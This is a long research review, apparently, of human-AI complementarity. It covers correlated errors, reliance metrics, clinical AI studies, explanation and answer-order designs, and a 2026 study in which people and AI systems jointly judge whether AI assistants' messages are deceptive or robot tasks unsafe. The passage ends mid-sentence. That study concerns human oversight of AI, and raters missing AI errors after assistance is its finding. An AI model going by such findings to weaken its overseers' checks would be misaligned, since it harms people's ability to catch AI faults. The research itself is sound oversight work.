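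Both papers predict that as AI improves, the AI alone will eventually outperform the human-AI pair. If a developer improves a system by giving it more cues at random from the same pool, it gains new and redundant cues in fixed proportions, so overlap stays roughly constant while capability rises. Overlap can change if the AI gets a new kind of data or if people shift their attention to other evidence. The prediction also assumes that people never learn to allow for overlap. If they fully allowed for it and gave the AI the right weight, the AI alone would never outperform the pair.

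### Measuring shared errors

Researchers can't count the cues a radiologist uses, so they usually look at whether people and AI systems make the same mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures the excess joint error, which is how much more often both are wrong than they would be if their errors were independent. In the earlier example with an oracle, the person was wrong on 30 of 100 claims, the AI on 20, and both on 8. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6 claims, so the excess is 2.

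Assistance can itself increase this kind of agreement. In that example, the person was right on 58 of the 80 claims that the AI got right and on 12 of the 20 that it got wrong. Suppose that after seeing the AI's answers, she is right on 64 of the 80 and 6 of the 20. Her total is still 70, so her accuracy alone would not show that an oracle choosing between her answers and the AI's would now get 86 claims right instead of 92.

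Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied how correlated errors limit what a pair can achieve. They distorted each of 1,200 photographs at four levels, producing 4,800 images in 16 categories, such as bears and ovens. Each of 145 participants classified 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, each in four versions, classified the same images. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence scores of two people, two networks, or one of each.

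The model estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's scores and a network's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A mixed pair therefore had more independent evidence to combine. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a mixed pair outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This test differs from synergy, which compares a pair with its own members.

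Mixed pairs passed only when the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy. In the theory, a mixed pair's accuracy rises with:

(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρa_Ha_M) / (1 − ρ²)

Here a_H and a_M measure how well the person and the machine tell right labels from wrong ones, and ρ is the correlation between their scores. Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for pairs of people and 0.71 for pairs of networks to predict when mixed pairs would outperform the other two. With those values and equally noisy scores, mixed pairs do so only if a_M is between about 79% and 139% of a_H. A lower correlation between person and machine widens this range, but the range is still limited when the correlation is zero.

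An AI can therefore be useful before it matches human accuracy, since a somewhat less accurate network may add more to one person's answer than another person would. But the participants never saw the networks' answers. The study measured how much a statistical model could gain by combining a person's answers with a network's, and people who combined them on their own might gain much less.

Such a model also needs past cases with known answers. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who doesn't know how accurate a new AI is, such as a scientist using a language model to predict the results of experiments nobody has run. The person wants a way of using the AI that is never worse than ignoring it, under any assumption they consider plausible, and better under at least one. For numerical predictions scored by squared error, such a rule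 exists only if:

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's own signal that is noise)

Here γ is the highest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth. If the noise share is 0.3 and δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.15. The condition is stricter for a better-informed person, whose signal contains less noise. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough.

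Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated in forecasting and social science data. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. This correlation makes it harder to guarantee a gain from using the AI's prediction, although someone who knew the true correlations could still benefit from any new information in it.

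### Radiologists and an X-ray classifier

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a revision of their 2023 working paper, reports the largest test of these ideas with professionals. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI, CheXpert, was an image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays. It gave a probability for each abnormality based only on the image.

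In the experiment's four conditions, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which gave the radiologists evidence the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues used three designs to deal with differences between radiologists and with memory of earlier cases:

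- 159 radiologists each assessed 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of any one patient.
- 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. They scored the radiologists partly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with an abnormality gets a higher rating than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's unaided judgement reached 0.88, so using both could do better than using the AI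 alone.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. They took the AI's probabilities into account, since seeing them reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%. But their average accuracy did not improve, and they worked about 4% more slowly. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the specialists' answer by 4.0%.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when it gave a near-zero probability of an abnormality and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also improved the judgments of radiologists who had been unsure without it and worsened the judgments of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

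Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. The first mistake alone could not have caused the harm, because a radiologist who made only that mistake would move in the right direction but not far enough, and would change a decision only when an ideal decision-maker would too. Treating the two sources of evidence as independent can push a decision too far. For example, a radiologist who has already allowed for a faint shadow may count it again when the AI reports a 40% chance of disease.

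This is good evidence that trained professionals neglect overlap, because it includes judgements of the same patients by the same radiologists with and without the AI. The specialists' average, used as the standard, could be wrong, but the results were similar under several other standards. It is less clear how far the results apply to newer systems. An AI that also reads the clinical history would be more accurate than CheXpert, but it would share more of its evidence with the radiologist.

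### How far the model's assumptions hold

The boundaries of the three regions depend on the type of question. For numerical estimates scored by squared error, Amin and colleagues find that any AI helps when overlap is below one half, even if the person neglects the overlap, and that a weak AI does harm when overlap is above one half. Synergy becomes impossible before overlap reaches 1, at 0.75 if the person's information is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand.

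The calculations for yes-or-no questions also assume that both answers are equally likely at the start, which is rarely true of fraud or disease. Kong and colleagues show that if the unaided person or the AI alone is at least as accurate as the pair under equal odds, that remains true under any other odds. Assuming equal odds therefore favors the pair, so managers can't rely on the table above for an exact cut-off.

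Fixed weights are a further simplification. The radiologists' estimates give them some support, since a similar rule, with one weight for the AI's evidence and one for the radiologist's own, reproduced the main patterns in the data. But Kong and colleagues call their rule a substantial simplification of how people reason. A person may trust one claim in an AI's explanation and dismiss the next because the AI misread a date, and a single value of trust can't describe both decisions.

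The most doubtful assumption is that the AI passes on the full strength of its evidence. Many systems show only an answer, so the person can't tell a near-certainty from a guess. In the image study by Steyvers and colleagues, mixed pairs were right about the most distorted images 74.8% of the time when the statistical model had the networks' confidence scores, and 70.1% when it had only their chosen labels.

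Even a perfectly calibrated probability combines all the AI's cues into one number, so the assessor can't tell which part of it is new to her. In the example with an overlap of 0.9, she can reach at most 84.2% using the AI's total. If the AI listed its cues separately and she counted only the unfamiliar ones, the same formulas give 84.4%. The gain is small, but about eight times the gain available from the total.

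## How disagreements between person and AI are settled

An AI system's evidence improves a decision only if the person acts on it. When the person and the AI give the same answer, the person usually keeps it. When their answers differ, the pair's accuracy depends on how often the person chooses the correct one.

Answer-first designs record what happens in these cases. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, sorted such records into reliance patterns. There are eight, because the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right (1) or wrong (0):

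| Pattern | Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | shared error kept |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | shared error corrected |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | bad override |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | good switch |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | bad switch |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | good override |
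| 110 | right | right | wrong | shared right answer dropped |
| 111 | right | right | right | shared right answer kept |

Four patterns end in a wrong decision: 000, where neither partner started with the right answer, and 010, 100 and 110, where at least one did.

### Scoring reliance

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers disagree about which cases to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main approaches, each used in ten of them.

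The older approach compares only the AI's answer with the final decision. It counts any wrong decision after wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out every case in which the person's first answer matched the AI's, since nobody can tell from such a case whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They score the remaining cases with two rates:

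- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = good switches / all cases in which only the AI was right
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = good overrides / all cases in which only the person was right

A person who always chose the right answer between their own and the AI's would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Underreliance is 1 − RAIR, and overreliance is 1 − RSR.

The choice of approach can reverse the diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues give counts for 1,548 decisions by radiologists who examined knee MRI scans with a simulated AI system. Those counts produce the following rates:

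| | Older approach | Schemmer and colleagues' approach |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 103 of 306 (34%) | 21 of 223 (9%) |
| Underreliance | 249 of 1,242 (20%) | 238 of 284 (84%) |

When the AI was right and the radiologists were initially wrong, they rejected its advice five times out of six. The older approach would still class them as too trusting, but in 82 of the 103 cases of apparent overreliance, they had already been wrong before they saw the advice. A hospital that responded to the 34% figure by training them to be more sceptical would probably make their decisions worse.

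The two rates need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's answer. They chose the reviews so that the AI judged half of them correctly. When the AI gave no explanations, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%. They took the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But a RAIR of 30% means participants also kept 70% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Participants seem to have stuck with their first answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

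A change that makes people follow the AI more often can raise relative AI reliance (RAIR) while lowering relative self-reliance (RSR). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, explanations that included examples were associated with both effects.

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for "appropriate reliance". Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the pair achieves synergy. Campagner and colleagues require only that good switches outnumber bad overrides and good overrides outnumber bad switches. Most of the evidence comes from people with little at stake. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 had novice participants and seven used a simulated AI.

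### Following too often and following at the wrong time

How often people follow an AI is a poor measure of how well they decide. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions and a person who accepts seven of its answers. All ten decisions are right if the person accepts the seven right answers and rejects the three wrong ones, but only four are right if the person accepts the three wrong answers and rejects three right ones. Someone who accepts seven answers at random would make 5.8 right decisions on average.

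A person who can't tell good advice from bad will, on average, never beat an AI that does better than chance. A person who rejects advice too often can't beat it either, however well they choose what to reject. To outperform an AI that is right 70% of the time, they must accept more than 40% of its answers, and for an AI that is right 90% of the time, more than 80%. A person can accept some wrong answers and still outperform the AI. If they accept 90% of the answers from an AI that is right 70% of the time, they can reach 80% accuracy if every answer they reject is wrong.

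Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two faults by measuring what each one costs. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. They then compare four scores:

- the baseline, which is the score of the better partner alone
- the benchmark R, which is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses between them
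- R_m, the best score that this ideal decision-maker could reach at the person's actual reliance level
- B, the score that the person actually reached

With Δ for the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, the two losses are:

- reliance loss = (R − R_m) / Δ
- discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / Δ

In the earlier oracle example, the AI alone scored 80 and the oracle 92, and the AI was right in 22 of the 34 disagreements. Suppose a careful enough reader could always tell who was right. Then R would be 92 and Δ would be 12.

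Two assessors each score 84 with the AI. The first adopts its answer in 22 disagreements, which is the ideal number, but the AI is wrong in four of them. Her reliance loss is zero and her discrimination loss is 8/12, or 0.67. The second adopts its answer in 28 disagreements. The best possible score with 28 adoptions is 86, so his reliance loss is 6/12, or 0.5, and his discrimination loss is 2/12, or 0.17. He mainly needs to follow the AI less often, but that would not help her because she needs to get better at recognising its mistakes.

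Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs achieved synergy, although participants followed the AI more often than was ideal. The reanalysis found that the reliance loss was very small and that most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected that overreliance was why explanations had not helped. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the AI's own score, so participants had almost no room to achieve synergy.

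The method's weak point is its benchmark, the performance of an ideal reader. When almost every case is unique, as with passages of text, researchers cannot measure this performance from data. Guo and colleagues first used an upper estimate, which in effect assumes that the ideal reader knows the answers. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate based on groups of similar cases.

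### When the pair beats each partner

The eight patterns also give an exact condition for synergy. The pair is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Two patterns, 011 and 111, are in both lists and cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other. The pair therefore beats the AI exactly when:

Pr(101) + Pr(001) > Pr(010) + Pr(110)

The person's first answer is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111. The same subtraction shows that the pair beats the person exactly when:

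Pr(011) + Pr(001) > Pr(100) + Pr(110)

If the person always keeps an answer they share with the AI, two patterns never occur: 001 (both wrong, final answer right) and 110 (both right, final answer wrong). The pair then beats the AI when good overrides outnumber bad ones, which is human correction. It beats the person when good switches outnumber bad ones, which Campagner and colleagues call algorithmic correction. Synergy requires both conditions, which they state as a theorem in a slightly rearranged form.

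In the knee MRI study, the radiologists overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. They also corrected one error they had shared with the AI and abandoned 11 right answers they had shared with it. In total, they fixed 203 of the AI's errors but replaced 249 of its right answers with wrong ones. The pair therefore gave 46 fewer right answers than the AI alone, with an accuracy of 77% against 80%.

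A study of colorectal lesions had the opposite result, with 954 good overrides and 251 bad ones. The doctors and AI together reached 80%, compared with 77% for the doctors alone and 73% for the AI alone.

These conditions hold for any set of records because they only rearrange the definition of accuracy. They can show that bad overrides kept the radiologists from achieving synergy, but not why the radiologists made those overrides or what would have prevented them.

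### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven answer-first studies of clinicians' diagnoses. The last column below shows the share of disagreements with the AI in which clinicians kept their own answer, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Joint | Good / bad overrides | Good / bad switches | Kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
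| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | 87% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | 68% |
| Bowel bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | 70% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | 74% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | 56% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | 73% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | 47% |

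The clinicians did better with the AI than without it in all seven studies, but only the last three showed synergy. The clinicians were the stronger partner in those three, though only barely for the X-rays, and the AI was stronger in the other four. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same association across a much larger set of experiments.

Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap". They argue that a strong AI can prevent synergy because users come to rely on it too much and so become less willing to correct it.

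The counts point to a different explanation, that clinicians too often overrode the AI when it was right. In the four studies where the pairs failed, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer 85% to 91% of the time, compared with 64% for colorectal lesions and 78% for ulcerative colitis, where the pairs succeeded. Even if the radiologists had never given up a right answer, they would have correctly overridden the AI 223 times, still fewer than the 238 times they overrode it wrongly. The same is true of the heart and bleeding studies. Resisting all bad advice would have been enough only in the inflammation study.

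The clinicians in these studies mostly went wrong by refusing good advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had already found this in the MRI data. The odds that a radiologist refused needed advice were 6.94 times the odds that they took it.

As with chess engines, a stronger AI makes synergy harder even if people's behaviour doesn't change, because keeping their own answers as often as before leads to fewer good overrides and more bad ones. A dominance trap may still exist elsewhere, for example among people who have used a reliable system for years. Testing for it would require an experiment that varied only the AI's accuracy.

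The seven studies are a weak basis for a general rule. Five used a simulated AI, and the two with a real one both achieved synergy. The bleeding, inflammation and colitis studies came from a single project with 274 participants and 30 cases each. With so few cases, differences as small as one percentage point could be due to chance. Some stated sample sizes also don't match the counts. For example, seven orthopaedists who each read 12 X-rays once would make 84 decisions, but the counts add up to 288.

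The colorectal study is the largest success. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, showed 504 videos of lesions to 21 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The endoscopists diagnosed every lesion once with the AI's diagnosis and once without it, and laboratory analysis of the tissue established the correct diagnosis. The AI's advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48 when it was right and divided them by 1.85 when it was wrong, so good advice had the larger effect.

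The endoscopists read each video first without AI, then with it at least two weeks later. Some changes of mind may reflect practice or ordinary inconsistency. This could help explain why the endoscopists corrected 245 errors that the AI had also made and abandoned 173 correct answers that the AI had also given. No group read the videos twice without the AI's diagnosis, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain would have occurred anyway.

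### Why good reliance and synergy can come apart

The inflammation and colitis studies show that reliance scores alone can't predict synergy. RAIR was 34% in both, while RSR was 85% for inflammation and 78% for colitis. By these measures, reliance was at least as good in the inflammation study, yet only the colitis study found synergy.

The difference lies in who was right when they disagreed. Let m be the number of cases in which only the person is right and n the number in which only the AI is right. If the person keeps all shared answers, then:

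- the pair beats the AI when RSR × m > (1 − RAIR) × n
- the pair beats the person when RAIR × n > (1 − RSR) × m

In the inflammation study, the AI was right in 534 disagreements and the clinicians in 397, so the clinicians had more chances to reject good advice than to correct bad advice. In the colitis study, the clinicians were right in 635 disagreements and the AI in 519, so refusing two-thirds of the good advice did less damage.

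The colitis study also showed synergy without appropriate reliance as Campagner and colleagues define it, since its RAIR of 34% is well below one half. An assessor can also meet their definition without achieving synergy. In the insurance example, where m is 12 and n is 22, an assessor who makes 14 good switches and 7 good overrides has a RAIR of 64% and an RSR of 58%, which meets the definition. But she also makes 8 bad overrides, so her total is 79, one short of the AI's 80.

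Campagner and colleagues list extra conditions under which appropriate reliance guarantees synergy. In the simplest case, people keep their own wrong answer over the AI's right one as often as they give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They also abandon answers that both they and the AI got right no more often than they correct answers that both got wrong. Few workplaces could be sure in advance that both conditions would hold.

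### Why no fixed rule is safe

An organisation that tries to avoid these problems by settling disagreements with a rule, such as following whichever partner is more confident, has no guarantee that the rule will work. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, even for partners whose confidence exactly matches how often they are right.

They assume that each partner gives a calibrated probability, which means that among all the claims to which a partner assigns an 80% chance of fraud, exactly 80% are fraudulent. A rule turns the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Suppose that 100 claims fall into these groups:

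| Number of claims | Person's probability of fraud | AI's probability of fraud | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | fraudulent |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | honest |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | honest |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | fraudulent |

Both partners are calibrated. The person gives an 80% probability of fraud to 75 claims, of which 60 are fraudulent, and 40% to the other 25, of which 10 are fraudulent. The AI's figures are the same. Either partner alone gets 75 of the 100 claims right by answering "fraudulent" whenever the probability is above one half.

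Following the more confident partner means labelling all 30 disputed claims "fraudulent", because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is. All 30 labels are wrong, and the total falls to 60. Averaging the probabilities gives 60% for these claims and leads to the same errors. Each partner's 80% is accurate across all the claims that receive it, but not across those to which the other partner gives 40%.

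Under the theorem, any fixed rule will do worse than both partners in some set of cases unless it, in effect, always follows the same partner. This also covers rules that use a separate probability for every case, although Campagner and colleagues describe the result as applying to rules based only on overall accuracy.

The one exception is that following a calibrated partner is always safe when that partner is completely certain. One partner can therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors, as in Meehl's case of the broken leg. A confidence of 95% isn't enough, because it may be far too high in the cases where the other partner disagrees.

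Synergy is still possible under the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee of it. A rule can work well when the partners' errors are independent, or when someone has learned from past cases how their answers relate to each other and to the truth. Records of the 100 claims above, for example, would show that disagreement indicated an honest claim, and a rule based on that would get 90 right. People can also re-examine the claim itself, which a rule that uses only two probabilities cannot do.

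## How advice is shown and which cases go to whom

No fixed rule for settling disagreements is safe, but designers can change what the person sees and which cases reach a person. Most research is about what the person sees.

### Explanations

For years, the main proposal was to have the AI explain its answers, so that people could reject advice when the explanation made no sense. Early results looked encouraging, because people with an AI that explained itself scored higher than people working alone.

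Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in nearly all these experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 87.0%.

They therefore picked test questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument for the answer.

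The pairs achieved synergy on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that explained the second most likely answer as well when the AI was unsure, but it did no better overall.

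### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argued in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people rarely study each explanation. Instead, they form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. The researchers borrowed a remedy from medicine called a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

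They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. One group had no help. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three groups each had a forcing function:

- **On demand:** participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.
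- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Update:** participants chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.

The forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with the two simple explanation designs, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing functions may help least the people who are least inclined to check. Ordinary users may also resist forcing functions. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across many kinds of tasks.

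Later work has focused on what explanations let people do. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and listed promising forms of explanation for generative AI, including ones that help people verify the answer and the AI's critiques of its own output. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 others corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, which left participants some of the work, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. The best form may also depend on the user. In a geography-guessing task in *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025), the effect of each type of explanation varied with people's experience and openness.

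A more radical option is to withhold the AI's verdict. In a 2026 fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, summarised in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. This fits the theory of overlap described earlier, because people who see the evidence can judge which parts are new to them.

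### Who answers first

The "update" design is the same answer-first design that researchers use to record changes of mind. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other arrangements in four medical studies. Fourteen radiologists read knee MRI scans, 44 medical professionals classified heart traces (ECGs), 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees assessed endoscopy videos of the bowel.

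| Arrangement | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI's answer shown from the start | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Clinician answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second clinician settles disagreements (simulated) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

In both studies that tested the order, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's answer from the start than when they answered first. Those who answered first did worse than the AI alone on MRI scans and ECGs, as in the table of seven clinical studies above. Those who saw the AI's answer first achieved synergy, beating both the AI and unaided clinicians.

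The meal experiment seems to contradict this because its participants had the opposite fault. When choosing ingredients, they followed too much bad advice, which a forcing function can reduce. The clinicians mostly refused good advice, and committing to an answer first probably led them to defend it. If so, the answer-first design lowers some of the joint scores that researchers use it to measure.

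However, differences other than the order could have affected these results. Each radiologist read different scans under the two orders. In the ECG study, random assignment split only 44 people into two groups, and the group that saw the AI's answer first never answered unaided, so nobody can check whether the two groups were equally skilled. The gap of 16 percentage points is large, but the study needs repeating with more people.

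In the last arrangement, which Cabitza and colleagues call displacement, no clinician sees the AI's answer. If the AI's answer matches the first clinician's, that answer stands. If it differs, a second clinician reads the case without knowing about the disagreement, and the second clinician's answer is final. The researchers simulated this arrangement by drawing pairs of clinicians' recorded first answers at random.

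Let H be the clinicians' accuracy and A the AI's. If all errors are independent and each question has two possible answers, then:

accuracy with displacement = HA + H(1 − H)A + H²(1 − A)

The first term covers cases in which the first clinician and the AI are both right. In the second, only the AI is right and the second clinician agrees with it. In the third, only the first clinician is right and the second clinician gives the same answer. For the MRI study, with H at 0.76 and A at 0.80, the formula gives 87%, the same as the simulation. It also explains the failure on ECGs, where a second clinician is right 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. For endoscopy it predicts about 89%, four points too high, perhaps because clinicians and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same videos.

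The formula implies that a fairly weak AI can be useful. If clinicians are right 85% of the time, an AI that is right about 70% of the time is enough to raise accuracy to 90%.

Part of that gain comes from the extra clinician, though. The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 32% of the MRI scans, so 100 scans would need about 132 human readings. Cabitza and colleagues did not give the other arrangements the same number of readings, which would have been a fairer test.

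### Judging whether AI systems behave safely

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, examines whether people and AI systems together can oversee other AI systems better than either can alone. It tests both how advice is shown and how cases are divided, using 3,957 questions with established answers from eight datasets. Raters had to decide, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Other questions concerned facts, cultural knowledge, puzzles, fairness and which of two replies a user had preferred.

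The 416 raters, recruited online, made 35,613 judgements, either without help or with one of two kinds of AI assistance. Three raters answered each question in each of these three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer. The AI systems were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers describe the room for improvement with two quantities:

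- opportunity (Ω) = share of questions on which the committee is right and the AI is wrong
- risk (R) = share of questions on which the committee is wrong and the AI is right

The oracle picks the right answer whenever either partner has it, so:

- oracle's accuracy = AI's accuracy + Ω
- oracle's gain over the better partner = the smaller of Ω and R

In the insurance example, the opportunity is 12 claims and the risk 22, so an oracle gains 12 claims over the AI's 80.

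Sonnet alone scored 65.3% and unassisted committees 62.5%. The committees were right on 12.7% of questions that Sonnet got wrong, and Sonnet was right on 15.5% that they got wrong. An oracle that picked the right answer whenever either had it would therefore have scored 78.0%. Some of this potential gain comes from the researchers' decision to keep only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%.

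A second AI system would have been a less useful partner for Sonnet than the committees were. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the committees overall, but the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets. Gemini and Sonnet tended to fail on the same questions. People were especially good at spotting unsafe robot tasks. On tasks that named the objects and actions explicitly, they correctly refused 48 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that they accepted. They were also too cautious, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted.

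### What assistance did to the raters' corrections

In the first form of assistance, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would not default to the answer it favoured. In the second, Gemini broke the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The rater could edit those and answer the rest. Gemini then combined all the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

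| Assistance | Committee accuracy, all questions | Where the AI alone was right | Where the AI alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the committees corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Based on these figures, an oracle choosing between Sonnet and the assisted committees would score about 72%, down from 78.0%. With Gemini, the oracle's score would fall from 76.6% to about 71%.

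Neither form of assistance worked as intended. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose a listed candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about preferred replies. On cultural questions, Gemini answered 96% of the subtasks itself and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people had little left to do.

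One case shows how assistance could spread an error. A user had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to say which of two nearly identical replies the user preferred. One reply ended with a question about a film the user had watched, and all three unassisted raters correctly chose it. Both models described the film question as out of place, and all six assisted raters chose the other reply. The film may have come up in an earlier part of the conversation that neither the raters nor the models were given.

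The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Both forms of assistance raised accuracy on fairness questions by more than 30 points, while candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions. On the factual questions, the assistants could not search the web, although the models could when they answered alone. In an earlier study by Xu and colleagues, subtasks helped with facts and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. They drew attention to what a conversation was about and away from whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

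The researchers warn that these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions in separate online studies in July and August 2026, and they can't confirm from their records that they assigned raters at random. Some groups were also small, and only 11 people supplied all the unassisted judgements about robots. Differences between raters could explain part of the change, but a less skilled group would normally do worse whether the AI was right or wrong. Accuracy instead rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong, as it would if raters copied the AI more often.

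Comparisons of this kind can easily go wrong, and the researchers had to correct two errors before calculating the results above. At first, the unassisted committees on one dataset had about seven members and the assisted ones about three. Because larger committees vote more accurately, assistance appeared to reduce accuracy there. On the cultural questions, the software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of their format but almost none from the subtask condition, which made the subtasks look better than they were.

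### Sending each case to the person or the AI

Instead of changing the advice, an organisation can let the AI handle some cases and pass the rest to people. Researchers call this deferral. A program that makes the choice is a router, and the usual signal is confidence: the AI keeps the cases it is sure about. The accuracy of the combined system is:

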